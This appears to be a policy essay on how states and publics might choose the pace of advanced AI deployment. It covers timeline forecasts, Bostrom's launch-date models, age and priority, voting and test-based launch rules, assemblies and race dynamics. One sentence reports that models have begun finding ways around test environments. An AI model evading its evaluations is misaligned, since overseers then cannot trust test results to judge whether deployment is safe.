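Well-informed people now disagree widely about how soon very powerful AI will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. The six authors gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

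Their main evidence was a report by the evaluator METR, which estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had sped up progress 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

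Their views had already moved that year. In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, brought forward his central estimate for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence. The November revision followed within three months, so a state that had adopted the August estimate would by then have been using one its authors had abandoned.

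Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait, with a central estimate of 2040 for full automation. In the podcaster Patel's (2026) *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would set off explosive growth in its own abilities and surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

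Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research without more computing power. Kokotajlo thinks automated researchers would probably use existing computers so much better that progress would accelerate greatly. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect improvements on that scale. Neither position depends on a discount rate, but the disagreement affects the pace they would choose. Both agree that the world needs a plan, but Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors call a pause or a substantial slowdown incredibly urgent.

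Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if AI is developed as fast as possible (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). His estimate assumes a particular policy, so it isn't directly comparable to estimates of what will happen after governments and companies have reacted. A few prominent people also can't show what the typical expert believes, since podcast guests tend to have strong opinions. To find out, a state would need to survey the whole field and ask everyone about the same policy and the same kind of disaster.

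### Whose probabilities should a state use?

The most natural approach is to take values from the public and probabilities from experts. Gilboa and colleagues quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who observed that people can sensibly ask an expert about probabilities, but not about what their own tastes should be. Bruno is the authority on how much a catastrophe would matter to him, but not on whether a model's safeguards will hold. If he has misjudged the safeguards, acting on his belief may harm him and everyone else.

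Citizens know some things that AI researchers don't, such as how their own hospital or employer would use a new system. A state should collect that knowledge as evidence, but this doesn't mean it should average a nurse's guess about the chance of extinction with an engineer's, especially if both are relying on the same news reports.

The division works well when experts roughly agree, but not when their estimates are far apart. The table shows what deployment would be worth if Anna and Bruno both accepted the same expert estimate but kept their own values.

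| Expert estimate of the risk | Anna | Bruno | Average of their values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +4.9 | +9.7 | +7.3 |
| 10% | −41 | +7 | −17 |
| 50% | −245 | −5 | −125 |

At a 1% risk both would deploy, at 10% they would disagree, and at 50% both would refuse, so whoever chooses the expert largely determines the decision. Averaging several experts' estimates does not avoid this, because somebody still has to choose the experts. Counting how many experts agree can also mislead, in the opposite way from the urn example. The November forecast had six authors, but they all relied most heavily on one METR report, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than six separate investigations would be.

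Experts also have interests. Erdil works for a company that builds advanced AI, and Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, notes that Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, although he was speaking as a private citizen. Forecasters who have published dramatic scenarios have a reputation at stake too. But a person's job is a poor guide to the direction of any bias. Christiano argues that AI companies should pause progress on their algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets, which is not an obvious position for a board member of an AI developer.

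Relying on AI companies for information may be a bigger problem than personal bias. Lifland and colleagues base some of their calculations on a graph Anthropic published of how much of its research it has automated, and others on self-reported productivity gains, which they warn may be too optimistic. An expert with no stake in the outcome can still be wrong if developers choose which figures to release.

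These objections are reasons not to trust any one expert or let a company choose the panel, but they don't make citizens' guesses more accurate. A state would do better to publish each expert's estimate separately, with the evidence behind it, and work out which choice the public's values support under each estimate. If every estimate leads to the same choice, the experts don't need to agree. If the choice changes, the state knows which disagreement to investigate first.

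Evidence could narrow Erdil and Kokotajlo's disagreement, because researchers can measure how much AI speeds up AI research as it happens. But waiting for that evidence is also a choice about pace. If Kokotajlo is right, the clearest evidence may come in 2027, after AI has taken over the research that a slowdown was meant to delay.

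## Should some people's urgency count for more?

Even if citizens agreed about the risk and shared the same values, they would want different launch dates, because some have much less time left to live than others. The table applies Bostrom's launch-date formula to a 50% risk of catastrophe that falls by 10% a year, with no pure time preference and no change in the quality of life after the launch.

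| Expected years left | Ideal wait if the chance of dying is constant | Ideal wait if it rises with age | Risk at launch if it rises with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 years | 3 years | 36% |
| 20 | 4.3 years | 9 years | 19% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19 years | 6% |
| 60 | 12.7 years | 30 years | 2% |

The second column follows Bostrom in assuming that each person's chance of dying stays the same from year to year. Someone with ten expected years left would have a 10% chance of dying in the first year and would launch almost at once. Adults' chance of dying actually grows by roughly 10% a year as they age, and the third column accounts for this. A woman with ten expected years left then has only a 4.5% chance of dying in the first year, so she would wait about three years for a safer launch.

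Allowing for ageing delays everyone's ideal date and widens the gap between the oldest and youngest people in the table from 12 years to 27. It is also more realistic, because about 0.8% of the world's people die each year, while Bostrom's constant rate for the average person implies 2.5%.

Serious illness has the same effect as old age. A 35-year-old man with three expected years left and a constant chance of dying would launch now at any risk below 76%. For patient people, poverty matters mainly because it shortens lives, since the promise of a better life hardly changes their ideal launch date. Someone with 30 expected years left would launch after 14 years, compared with 19 years for someone with 40 left.

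### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. This is a stronger claim than that $100 usually does more good for a poor person. In Bostrom's example, a rich man who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home might benefit from $100 as much as a poor man would, but a prioritarian would still give it to the poor man.

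Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, since the people with most to gain from one tend to be old, ill or poor. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom notes that this only partly closes the gap in remaining years of life.

Suppose half of a country's people have ten expected years left and half have forty, with chances of dying that rise with age. The launch date that gives them the most years of life in total is 6.7 years away. If the government counts every year gained by the first group twice, the best date is 5.1 years away. If it counts the second group's years twice, the best date is 9.4 years away. Even equal weights give urgency a good deal of influence. The resulting date is much closer to the three years that the first group wants than to the 19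 that the second group wants, because many more of the first group die during each year of waiting.

### Four ways to count a lifespan

To apply prioritarianism, a government has to decide who is worse off. Bostrom considers four ways the length of a life might affect that decision.

| What makes someone badly off | Who gets priority | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Few years remaining | the old and the gravely ill | earlier |
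| Few years already lived | the young | later |
| A short life in total | in rich countries, people around 80 more than the young | earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Not reaching a "full cup" of about seventy years | people who may die before seventy | significantly later |

Bostrom explains the third row by arguing that people of about 80 in rich countries have the shortest expected lifespans, because children there will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most children will. The pattern is harder to work out in poor countries, because many children there die very young.

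Bostrom argues against counting only the years already lived. He imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, with a genetic condition that will kill both at 30. A single dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less time. The view also gives weight to even small differences in age. Wagland, in *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life*, points out that always favouring the younger person would put someone of 35 ahead of someone of 36.

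Bostrom rejects the full cup too, arguing that people confuse age with the frailty and loneliness that often come with it. If AI restored old people's health and their friends were still alive, a year at 90 could be as good as a year at 30. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live.

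### The fair innings argument

The full cup resembles an older idea in medical ethics. In *The Value of Life*, the philosopher John Harris (1985) asks whom doctors should save when they cannot save everyone. He first argues against any preference for the young, because everyone who wants to go on living values the rest of their life, however long it turns out to be, and suffers the same injustice if someone cuts it short. Refusing to rescue a woman from an accident because she already has terminal cancer would punish her twice for the same bad luck.

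On that argument, a government would count deaths and ignore how many years each person lost. If 0.8% of people die in each year of waiting, launching in about 19 years minimizes the expected number of deaths up to and including the launch. Treating every death as equally bad therefore doesn't lead to a rush, even though it gives a dying man of 80 as strong a claim as a student.

Harris then considers the fair innings argument, which treats about seventy years as a reasonable share of life. Anyone who dies sooner has missed out, while any further years are "a sort of bonus". On this view, when doctors can prolong an old person's life only by letting a younger person die, they may save the younger person. Harris calls this a "counsel of despair" and would use it only when it is clearly impossible to save everyone.

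Bostrom's reply to the full cup does not refute this argument, which is about who should give way in a forced choice. Harris never claims that life after seventy is worth little, so evidence that people of 80 badly want to live is no objection. Deciding when to launch AI could be such a choice, since old people would die during a delay and a hurried launch would endanger the young. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the fair share of life, on the fair innings view, would rise if living to 500 became normal. But nobody lives to 500 yet, and the young would bear the risk of a failed launch before anyone knew whether such lifespans were possible.

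Suppose a woman of 30 has an 80% chance of reaching 70 without advanced AI, and her yearly chance of dying stays constant until then. A government that only wanted to maximise her chance of reaching 70 would launch advanced AI in about 23 years, when the risk from launching had fallen to 4%. It would still launch eventually because AI could also save people who would otherwise die at 45.

In *Intergenerational Equity* (1997), the economist Alan Williams made the fair innings idea more flexible by counting the quality of a person's whole life as well as its length. He concluded that fairness requires more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would. But a man of 72 who has been ill since his twenties may not have had a fair innings by this standard. Wagland raises a similar objection to Harris's version, since an old woman who has had a hard life may have enjoyed less than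 a man half her age.

Bostrom is right that years after seventy can be worth as much as earlier ones, but fairness still gives a government reason not to risk many young lives to provide those later years. The four views also agree more than the table suggests. A woman of 25 with leukaemia has lived few years, has few left, will have a short life in total and is far from seventy, so her urgency should count for more under all four views. Whether the urgency of a healthy man of 85 should count for more depends entirely on which view the government adopts.

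### Replies to the case for urgency

The young have the most years to lose if a launch fails, but how much this matters depends on how many years a successful launch would add. If everyone could then expect 1,400 more years, someone with ten years left would be better off launching now than never as long as the risk of failure was below 99%. For someone with sixty years left, the limit would be 96%, so the two would differ mainly in how long they could wait. If success added only 20 years to each life, the limits would be 67% and 25%. The old would then be asking the young to risk far more years than they risked themselves, for the same gain.

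Old people also care about their families. If a mother has ten expected years left, her daughter has forty, and the mother values both lives equally, she would launch after 6.7 years instead of three. With two such daughters, she would wait 9.4 years. As Bostrom expects, such concern may well leave the average preferred date unchanged, but it brings the dates that mothers and daughters want much closer together. A government that assumed people were selfish would therefore overestimate the conflict between generations.

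Another reply is that the poor may not receive the benefits soon. If a treatment reached them ten years after the launch, only 37% of those with ten expected years left would live to receive it, assuming a constant chance of dying. The poor would still face the full danger from the first day. A government that hurries for their sake should therefore show how it will pay for and deliver their treatment, because otherwise it is using their urgency to justify a benefit for other people.

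Some may also refuse a risk that others take on their behalf. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. Hardly anyone would agree. But suppose one passenger is having a heart attack, and arriving five minutes sooner would raise her chance of survival by ten percentage points. On average, jumping would now save 0.1 lives and lose 0.04. Her emergency is a strong reason for the others to consider the jump, but the driver should still ask them first.

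For AI, Häggström wants democratic consent rather than giving everyone a veto. He also warns against applying the same limit to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Arguments from urgency make this easy to overlook, because dying patients will have equally strong claims at every release.

### Treating people without launching the system

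A woman with leukaemia needs a treatment, and she might get one without a general launch. Specialised medical AI could help find it, or a developer could keep a more capable system in a secure laboratory and release only the drugs it designed. Bostrom allows that specialised uses of very advanced AI might produce medical breakthroughs without full deployment.

The physician Emilia Javorsky thinks the promise that superintelligence will cure cancer distorts the debate about pace. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026) summarises the argument she opposes as the claim that anyone who wants to slow AI down is "essentially letting people die". In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, she argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and badly designed incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence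 does. Javorsky works for the institute, a campaign group, but people outside it make similar points. Martin Borch Jensen, the chief scientist of a biotechnology company, told Transformer that AI will hit a bottleneck wherever researchers need data they cannot produce at scale, such as observations of tumours growing in living animals.

Clinical trials are another obstacle. Amodei has speculated that they might take a year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier. If the critics are right, delaying general AI would lead to fewer deaths than the daily death toll suggests, and governments could save many patients sooner by improving data and trials. But their evidence concerns medicine as researchers practise it now, so it does not show what a much more capable system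 could achieve. Specialised tools may also help a great deal. Trey Ideker, who leads a US government-funded cancer research programme, told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could make a "massive dent" in cancer within eight years, though AI alone would not solve it.

Patients have argued for decades about how early they may take a new drug. In the United States, gravely ill people can ask the Food and Drug Administration for permission to take one that is still in trials. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that they have no constitutional right to such drugs. Since 2018, the Right to Try Act has let some patients take drugs that have completed only the first phase of trials, without the agency's permission, if the manufacturer agrees to supply them. Supporters believe that dying people should be free to take risks with their own lives. Critics reply that early trials reveal little about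 whether a drug works, and that sellers can exploit desperate people. They also fear that fewer patients will join later trials if they can get the drug outside them, leaving future patients without good evidence.

The supporters' argument cannot justify launching a general AI system, because a patient who takes an experimental drug risks mainly their own life, while a launch would put everyone at risk. But it can justify early access to AI-designed drugs, provided doctors record the results so that later patients benefit. The laboratory would still have to keep the system secure. If only a dangerous system could design the drug, running it for medical research would carry some of the danger the delay was meant to avoid.

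Patient organisations have asked for both access and caution. The National Health Council's *Statement for the Record* (2025), submitted to a US House committee in September, calls for timely coverage of new treatments and careful oversight of AI. The council's more than 180 members include drug companies as well as patient groups. ACS CAN, the advocacy arm of the American Cancer Society, wants the government to specify who is accountable when medical AI harms a patient. Neither group takes a position on how fast companies should develop general AI, so politicians who invoke patients to argue for speed or a pause cannot cite them for support. It would also be a mistake to assume that ill or disabled people would gamble their lives for a cure, similar to the one the relatives and carers made in Bostrom's hospital example.

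Better medicine would also reduce the disagreement about the launch. If a new treatment gave a patient twenty expected years instead of ten, her ideal launch date would move from about three years away to nine. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting fifty years for a launch would then carry no more risk of dying than waiting less than ten years does today. A government that wants time for safety research therefore has a good reason to spend heavily on medicine during the delay. Some people would still not live long enough to be treated, and an early launch would remain their only hope.

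## Can a public choose a pace without agreeing on a discount rate?

People who will never agree on how much weight to give future wellbeing can still agree on what to do, as members of a parliament do when they set a pension age. A good procedure for choosing the pace of AI deployment would give present citizens a real say, protect people who have no vote, and produce a plan that later governments keep.

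### Voting on a launch date

Suppose every citizen names an ideal launch date and the government picks the median, so that as many people want an earlier launch as a later one. In Bostrom's basic launch model, this date would beat any other in a straight vote, because each person's expected value rises to a single peak and then falls. The gain from waiting a little longer is proportional to:

P × (m0 + ρ + r) − (m0 − m1)

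Here P is the risk of launching at that moment, r is the rate at which safety research lowers it, and m0 and m1 are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. Only P changes over time, and it only falls. The gain can therefore change sign only once, from positive to negative, at the person's ideal date. The same is true if the chance of dying rises with age.

Suppose five citizens want AI deployed in 0, 3, 9, 19 and 30 years, and each likes dates less the further they fall before or after their ideal. In a vote between nine years and nineteen, the three who want the earliest dates choose nine. In a vote between nine and three, the three who want the latest dates choose nine. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with preferences like these, the median ideal date beats any other in a majority vote. The result is the same whether someone wants a late launch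 out of patience or fear, and exaggerating doesn't help. If the most cautious citizen demands 300 years instead of 30, the average date moves from 12 years to 66, but the median stays at nine.

But a vote ignores how much people stand to lose. The next table shows how many more years people in each group can expect to live in the earlier example. Half the country has ten expected years left and half has forty, and the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

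| Launch date | Person with ten years left | Person with forty years left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 765 | 890 | 828 |
| In 6.7 years | 700 | 1,050 | 875 |
| In 19 years | 120 | 1,240 | 680 |

If slightly more than half of voters belong to the younger group, the country launches in 19 years. Each older person then loses 580 expected years compared with a launch in 6.7 years, and each younger person gains 190. If slightly more than half belong to the older group, the country launches in three years. A few voters can therefore move the date by 16 years, and neither date is close to the best one for the whole population.

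The median result also fails if some people's preferences have two peaks. Suppose Maud has ten expected years left and Owen has twenty, and both expect the risk to start at 50% and fall by 10% a year. Priya has forty expected years left and thinks today's risk is 30%. She expects no progress until a new safety method arrives in year eight and cuts the risk to 2%. For simplicity, each has a constant chance of dying until the launch.

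| Expected years of life | Launch now | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maud | 700 | 602 | 432 |
| Owen | 700 | 773 | 709 |
| Priya | 980 | 870 | 1,077 |

Maud and Priya prefer launching now to launching in five years. Maud and Owen prefer five years to ten. But Owen and Priya prefer ten years to now, so every date loses a majority vote to another, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. Priya's view is plausible, since Bostrom expects safety research to speed up suddenly once researchers have the finished system to study.

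Cycles like this can also arise when people vote on several things at once, such as a launch date together with a safety budget. Jackson and Yariv showed that majority votes on whole plans for consumption over time generally produce cycles. Millner and Heal describe how to avoid them by holding a series of votes, each only on what to do now. The result then follows the median voter's plan. With pure time preferences of 1%, 3% and 10%, voters would act like one person with a rate of 3%. A committee that added up their valuations, weighted to make each voter's total equal, would act like a person with a rate of 4.7%. On Millner and Heal's assumptions, a majority prefers the voters' plan to the committee's, and in this example the voters' plan does better even by the committee's own measure. A country could pace AI deployment this way by voting each year on how much more capability to allow,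 though a launch that nobody can undo is harder to divide into yearly decisions.

A date that wins a vote today may not last, because the electorate changes. Suppose the median voter has forty expected years left, so the country decides to launch in 19 years, when the risk will have fallen below 7%. By then, that voter is older and ready to go ahead. But the new median voter again has forty years left and would rather wait about ten more years. The electorate after that would add another five or six. The old lose each of these votes, and although the postponements shrink, the launch comes after more than forty years instead of 19, without any individual having changed their mind.

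Children cannot vote, and neither can people in other countries, who would face the same danger from a launch. A vote protects these groups only if enough voters care about them.

### Voting on a test instead of a date

A government could instead decide what evidence it needs before a launch and leave the date open. In Bostrom's testing model, the system's initial chance of causing a catastrophe is unknown, and is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers run a new test each time safety work has cut that chance by another fifth. The probability of failing a test equals the system's chance of causing a catastrophe at the time.

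| Tests so far | Estimated risk if nobody tests | Estimated risk if it passes every test | Estimated risk if it fails every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| Two | 32% | 13% | 56% |
| Three | 26% | 9% | 47% |

Someone willing to launch at a 20% risk would launch after two passes but keep waiting after three failures, whereas a fixed launch date would be the same in both cases.

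People who could not agree on a date may still accept a rule of this kind, because much of their disagreement is about what the tests will find. Suppose two citizens both want to launch once the risk falls from 50% to 20%. One expects the risk to fall by a tenth each year, and the other expects it to fall by half. The first expects to wait nearly nine years and the second only 16 months, so they would disagree over any date, but they can sign the same rule today. Each expects the rule to work out their way, as in the spurious agreement between Anna and Bruno, but here the launch will depend on the evidence rather than on what either of them believed.

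Different discount rates still affect the risk at which people would launch. If life would be twice as good after the launch and the risk falls by 10% a year, a patient person would launch once the risk reached 19%, and someone with a pure time preference of 3% would launch at 25%. But Bostrom notes that tests like these usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The two people's six-point disagreement is smaller than the error in any measurement they could use to settle it, so it would be odd to let it prevent an agreement.

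Differences in remaining life are harder to deal with. On the earlier figures, someone with ten expected years left would launch at a risk of 36%, while someone with sixty would wait until the risk fell to 2%. Tests can distinguish between those risks, so no pass mark will satisfy both people. A rule based on evidence therefore handles conflicting beliefs well and conflicting discount rates fairly well, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between old and young.

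Tying deployment to test results protects people without a vote better than a fixed date does, if the pass mark is strict and the tests are honest. Honest tests are hard to guarantee. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, the political scientist Hélène Landemore notes that models have begun to find ways around test environments. She also doubts that evaluators hired by AI companies, using thresholds the companies chose, could reassure a rival. People need to agree on the tests and the testers before anyone knows the results, because otherwise the losing side will have good reason to dispute the results.

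A regulator can apply the same idea to gradual scaling. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a firm that may know more than its regulator and care less about harm to others. In each period, the regulator caps how far the firm may scale up the technology at the level it would choose if it ran the firm, and it changes the cap as evidence arrives. A firm that scales up to the cap does what the regulator would have done, and one that stays below it probably has bad news that the regulator lacks. Society benefits from that restraint.

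Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences they allow it to have. Among policies with that guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. But the proof assumes a regulator with a single, settled view of benefits and harms, which a divided public lacks. The theorem is a good reason to use a cap, but people with different discount rates would still have to agree on where to set it.

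### Going slowly when mistakes are permanent

The case for gradual adoption depends on what people can learn before they commit themselves. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back.

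In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still to come, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Half of the sectors using the technology when a disaster happens cannot abandon it, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. The table applies this condition at their discount rate of 4%, with the old technology growing at 2% a year.

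| Growth of the new technology | Safest sector adopts | Half have adopted | Most dangerous sector adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | after 18 years | after 35 years | after 43 years |
| 3.8% a year | after 9 years | after 48 years | after 59 years |

A faster-growing technology is worth adopting sooner in uses where little can go wrong, but it should be adopted later in the most dangerous ones. Its power to do damage grows along with its usefulness, and when the long-run benefits are very large, a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them. If the possible damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth instead favours earlier adoption.

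The discount rate affects these dates a good deal. At 6% instead of 4%, with the slower of the two new technologies, the safest sector would adopt after 12 years and the most dangerous after 31. But when sectors differ only in how much damage they could suffer, they adopt in the same order at every rate. A patient citizen and an impatient one could both support starting with the safest uses, and postpone their argument about the rest until they know more. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend a similar policy, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Firms in sectors with low potential damage may use the technology freely, while the others have to wait until a set date. They show that if firms bear only part of the damage they cause, some policy of this kind always improves on leaving them alone.

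However, they assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how widely the technology spreads. Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if regulators learn about harms mainly by seeing AI in use, faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner. This argument is persuasive for faults that do limited damage, such as errors in a hospital's booking system, but not for a catastrophe that nobody would survive.

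A stronger objection is that waiting can also do permanent harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, delay only reduces output, but a death during a delay is as irreversible as AI adoption in a sector that cannot switch back. Suppose a medical AI system would save 10,000 lives a year if it worked, but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would kill many people before anyone could stop it. A year of testing would reveal the flaw. On average, 9,000 people whom the system would have saved (90% of 10,000) would die during that year, so waiting is worthwhile only if the flaw would kill more than 90,000 people. If testing had only a 50% chance of revealing the flaw, the threshold would be 180,000.

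Irreversibility therefore favours delay only when the possible disaster is much larger than the losses from waiting and people are likely to learn something by waiting. Extinction easily meets the first condition, and it would also wipe out the people who have no vote. Most medical uses of AI do not meet that condition, which is another reason to treat them separately.

### Paying people to accept a date

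People who lose by a decision may accept it if those who gain compensate them. Millner and Heal point out that almost every public project leaves somebody worse off, so a rule that everyone must gain would block nearly all of them. Actually compensating the losers would respect them far more than the usual test does, which requires only that the winners could compensate them in theory.

Compensation works best for the people who are easiest to pay. For example, a truck driver who fears for his job might drop his objection to faster AI deployment if the state guaranteed his income until retirement.

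Payment can also keep people to a plan. Nora and Carl dropped their plan to wait in year 30. Valued from today, Carl loses only 0.2 units from that wait and Nora gains 2.7. She could therefore pay him one unit now for his promise to wait, and both would be better off by their own standards. In year 30 Carl will wish he had not promised, but he will already have been paid. The state would have to enforce the bargain, and a parliament that includes many people like Carl might repeal it.

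They could not make the same deal about a choice they face today, because Carl would need at least 4.2 units to agree to wait and Nora would gain only 3.6. Compensation shows which delays their supporters value enough to compensate the people who oppose them, but it does not remove conflicts over timing.

Paying people to accept a risk of death is much harder. The money would have to arrive before the launch, since nobody could collect it after a catastrophe. If people wanted £20,000 each to accept an extra 1% chance of dying, a country of 60 million would need £1.2 trillion. Paying everyone on Earth would take about £160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Poor people might accept less because they need the money more, so a government that looked for the cheapest bargain would buy consent from the poorest. People who are dying cannot bargain over a delay on equal terms either,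 because no sum of money can replace their only chance of a cure, and future people cannot bargain at all.

### Asking a few citizens to think it over

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen largely at random, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Politicians and campaigners have asked for several on AI. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in June. DDI's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a call for a permanent UK assembly from an Edinburgh event for officials, experts and other interested parties. Landemore wants a global assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to set the pace of the most advanced systems.

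EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one such assembly. The Swiss university centre and the University of Geneva invited 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland to complete a survey. Of the 734 who answered, 177 were willing and able to give up four days. The organisers chose 40 of them by a weighted lottery designed to match the population in age, sex, education and political outlook. The group met over two weekends in November 2025 and spent the first day learning about AI and agreeing on rules for discussion.

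The lottery corrected some of the bias among volunteers. People with a university education made up 44% of those who answered the survey, 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the final group. The lottery could not correct every bias, because only 2.5% of the people invited had volunteered, and they may have cared more about AI than those who did not.

The participants made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, help for people changing careers and labels for work made by humans. They said AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and called on the authorities to act without delay. This complaint differs from the one pollsters usually record. Given four days, the group focused more on how quickly the state should prepare for AI than on when companies should release it.

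The survey came before the meetings, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. Deliberative polls are better for this because the organisers ask the same questions before and after the discussion. Stanford researchers and Meta ran one in October 2023 with about 1,500 people in four countries, but it covered how chatbots should behave, not how fast companies should develop AI. In a poll on pace, the organisers could ask each person for their ideal date and the highest launch risk they would accept. If discussion brought people's estimates of the danger together but left their dates far apart, the organisers would know that a difference in values remained.

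Forty people are too few to settle a close question. If 55% of a population wanted a later launch, there would be about a one in five chance that more members of a random group of 40 wanted an earlier one. An assembly is better suited to proposing a pass mark or the terms of a delay, which parliament or a referendum could then approve. It can also include people who can't vote in elections. The Swiss organisers invited residents from the age of 16, and not all of the participants were Swiss nationals. But a government doesn't have to keep an assembly's recommendations, so politicians can drop them when they no longer find them useful.

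### Speaking for people who are not yet born

People alive today can be asked to represent future people, whom no lottery can select. In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues developed a method called Future Design, in which some participants act as members of a future generation. In a 2017 laboratory experiment by Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and others, groups of three decided how to divide money, knowing that taking more for themselves would leave less for the next group. When one member was assigned to represent later groups, 60% of groups made the sustainable choice, compared with 28% of groups without such a member.

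The town of Yahaba tried the method in 2015, asking some residents to plan as if they were living there in 2060. Those residents gave more weight to slow, difficult problems than residents who planned from the present. These results suggest that people can take a longer view without first agreeing on a lower discount rate. The laboratory stakes were small, though, and some participants may just have done what they thought the organisers wanted.

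The method is particularly weak for AI because someone who imagines living in 2060 has already assumed that people are still alive then. They may think about polluted rivers or worn-out water pipes, but the exercise leaves out extinction. They might even wish their ancestors had launched AI sooner, because they picture themselves enjoying the benefits. An organiser would need to give participants several futures to consider, including one in which humans are extinct.

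Wales has given the task to a permanent official. Under a 2015 law, its public bodies must try to meet present needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. The Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies and can review how well they consider the long term. They must respond publicly to the Commissioner's recommendations and need a good reason not to follow them, but the Commissioner cannot block a decision. The first Commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway around Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. Ministers also cited the cost and the damage to wildlife, so it is hard to know how much Howe influenced the decision.

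An official like this could make a government explain publicly why a launch was fair to later generations, and could keep raising their interests after an assembly had ended. Leaving elected politicians in charge respects present citizens but gives future people only weak protection. A Commissioner with a veto could protect them better, but would need some view of how much their interests count, so people would then argue about discounting when choosing the Commissioner. Such offices are also easy to remove. Israel's parliament set up a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse after a single term.

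## What may developers decide alone, and what is for states?

Assemblies and parliaments take time to act, and until they do, AI companies set the pace whenever they train or release a model. Even if the people who run these companies want the pace that is best for everyone, their companies are unlikely to choose it.

### Why a company's pace differs from the public's

Suppose a company's investors require a return of 12% a year, and launching a new system today carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe means only that the profits never arrive, launching now is worth 90% of the full profit on average. Launching in a year is worth at most 89% (1 ÷ 1.12), so the investors would refuse to wait even if the delay removed the danger. A state that discounted at 2%, which most experts on discounting find acceptable, would wait if the delay cut the danger to about 8%. Most of the 12% compensates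 investors for financial risk, but it affects the launch date just as impatience would.

A company loses even more by waiting when it has a rival. In a simple example, two companies compete for a profit of 100. If only one hurries, that company takes 80. Each company that hurries adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which would leave both with nothing. The table shows each company's expected profit.

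| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 50, B 50 | A 19, B 76 |
| A hurries | A 76, B 19 | A 45, B 45 |

Whatever B does, A expects more from hurrying, and the same is true for B. Both therefore hurry and expect 45 each, although they would have 50 each if both waited. Companies in this position would benefit from a law that bound them all, so they can be both sincere and self-interested when they ask for one.

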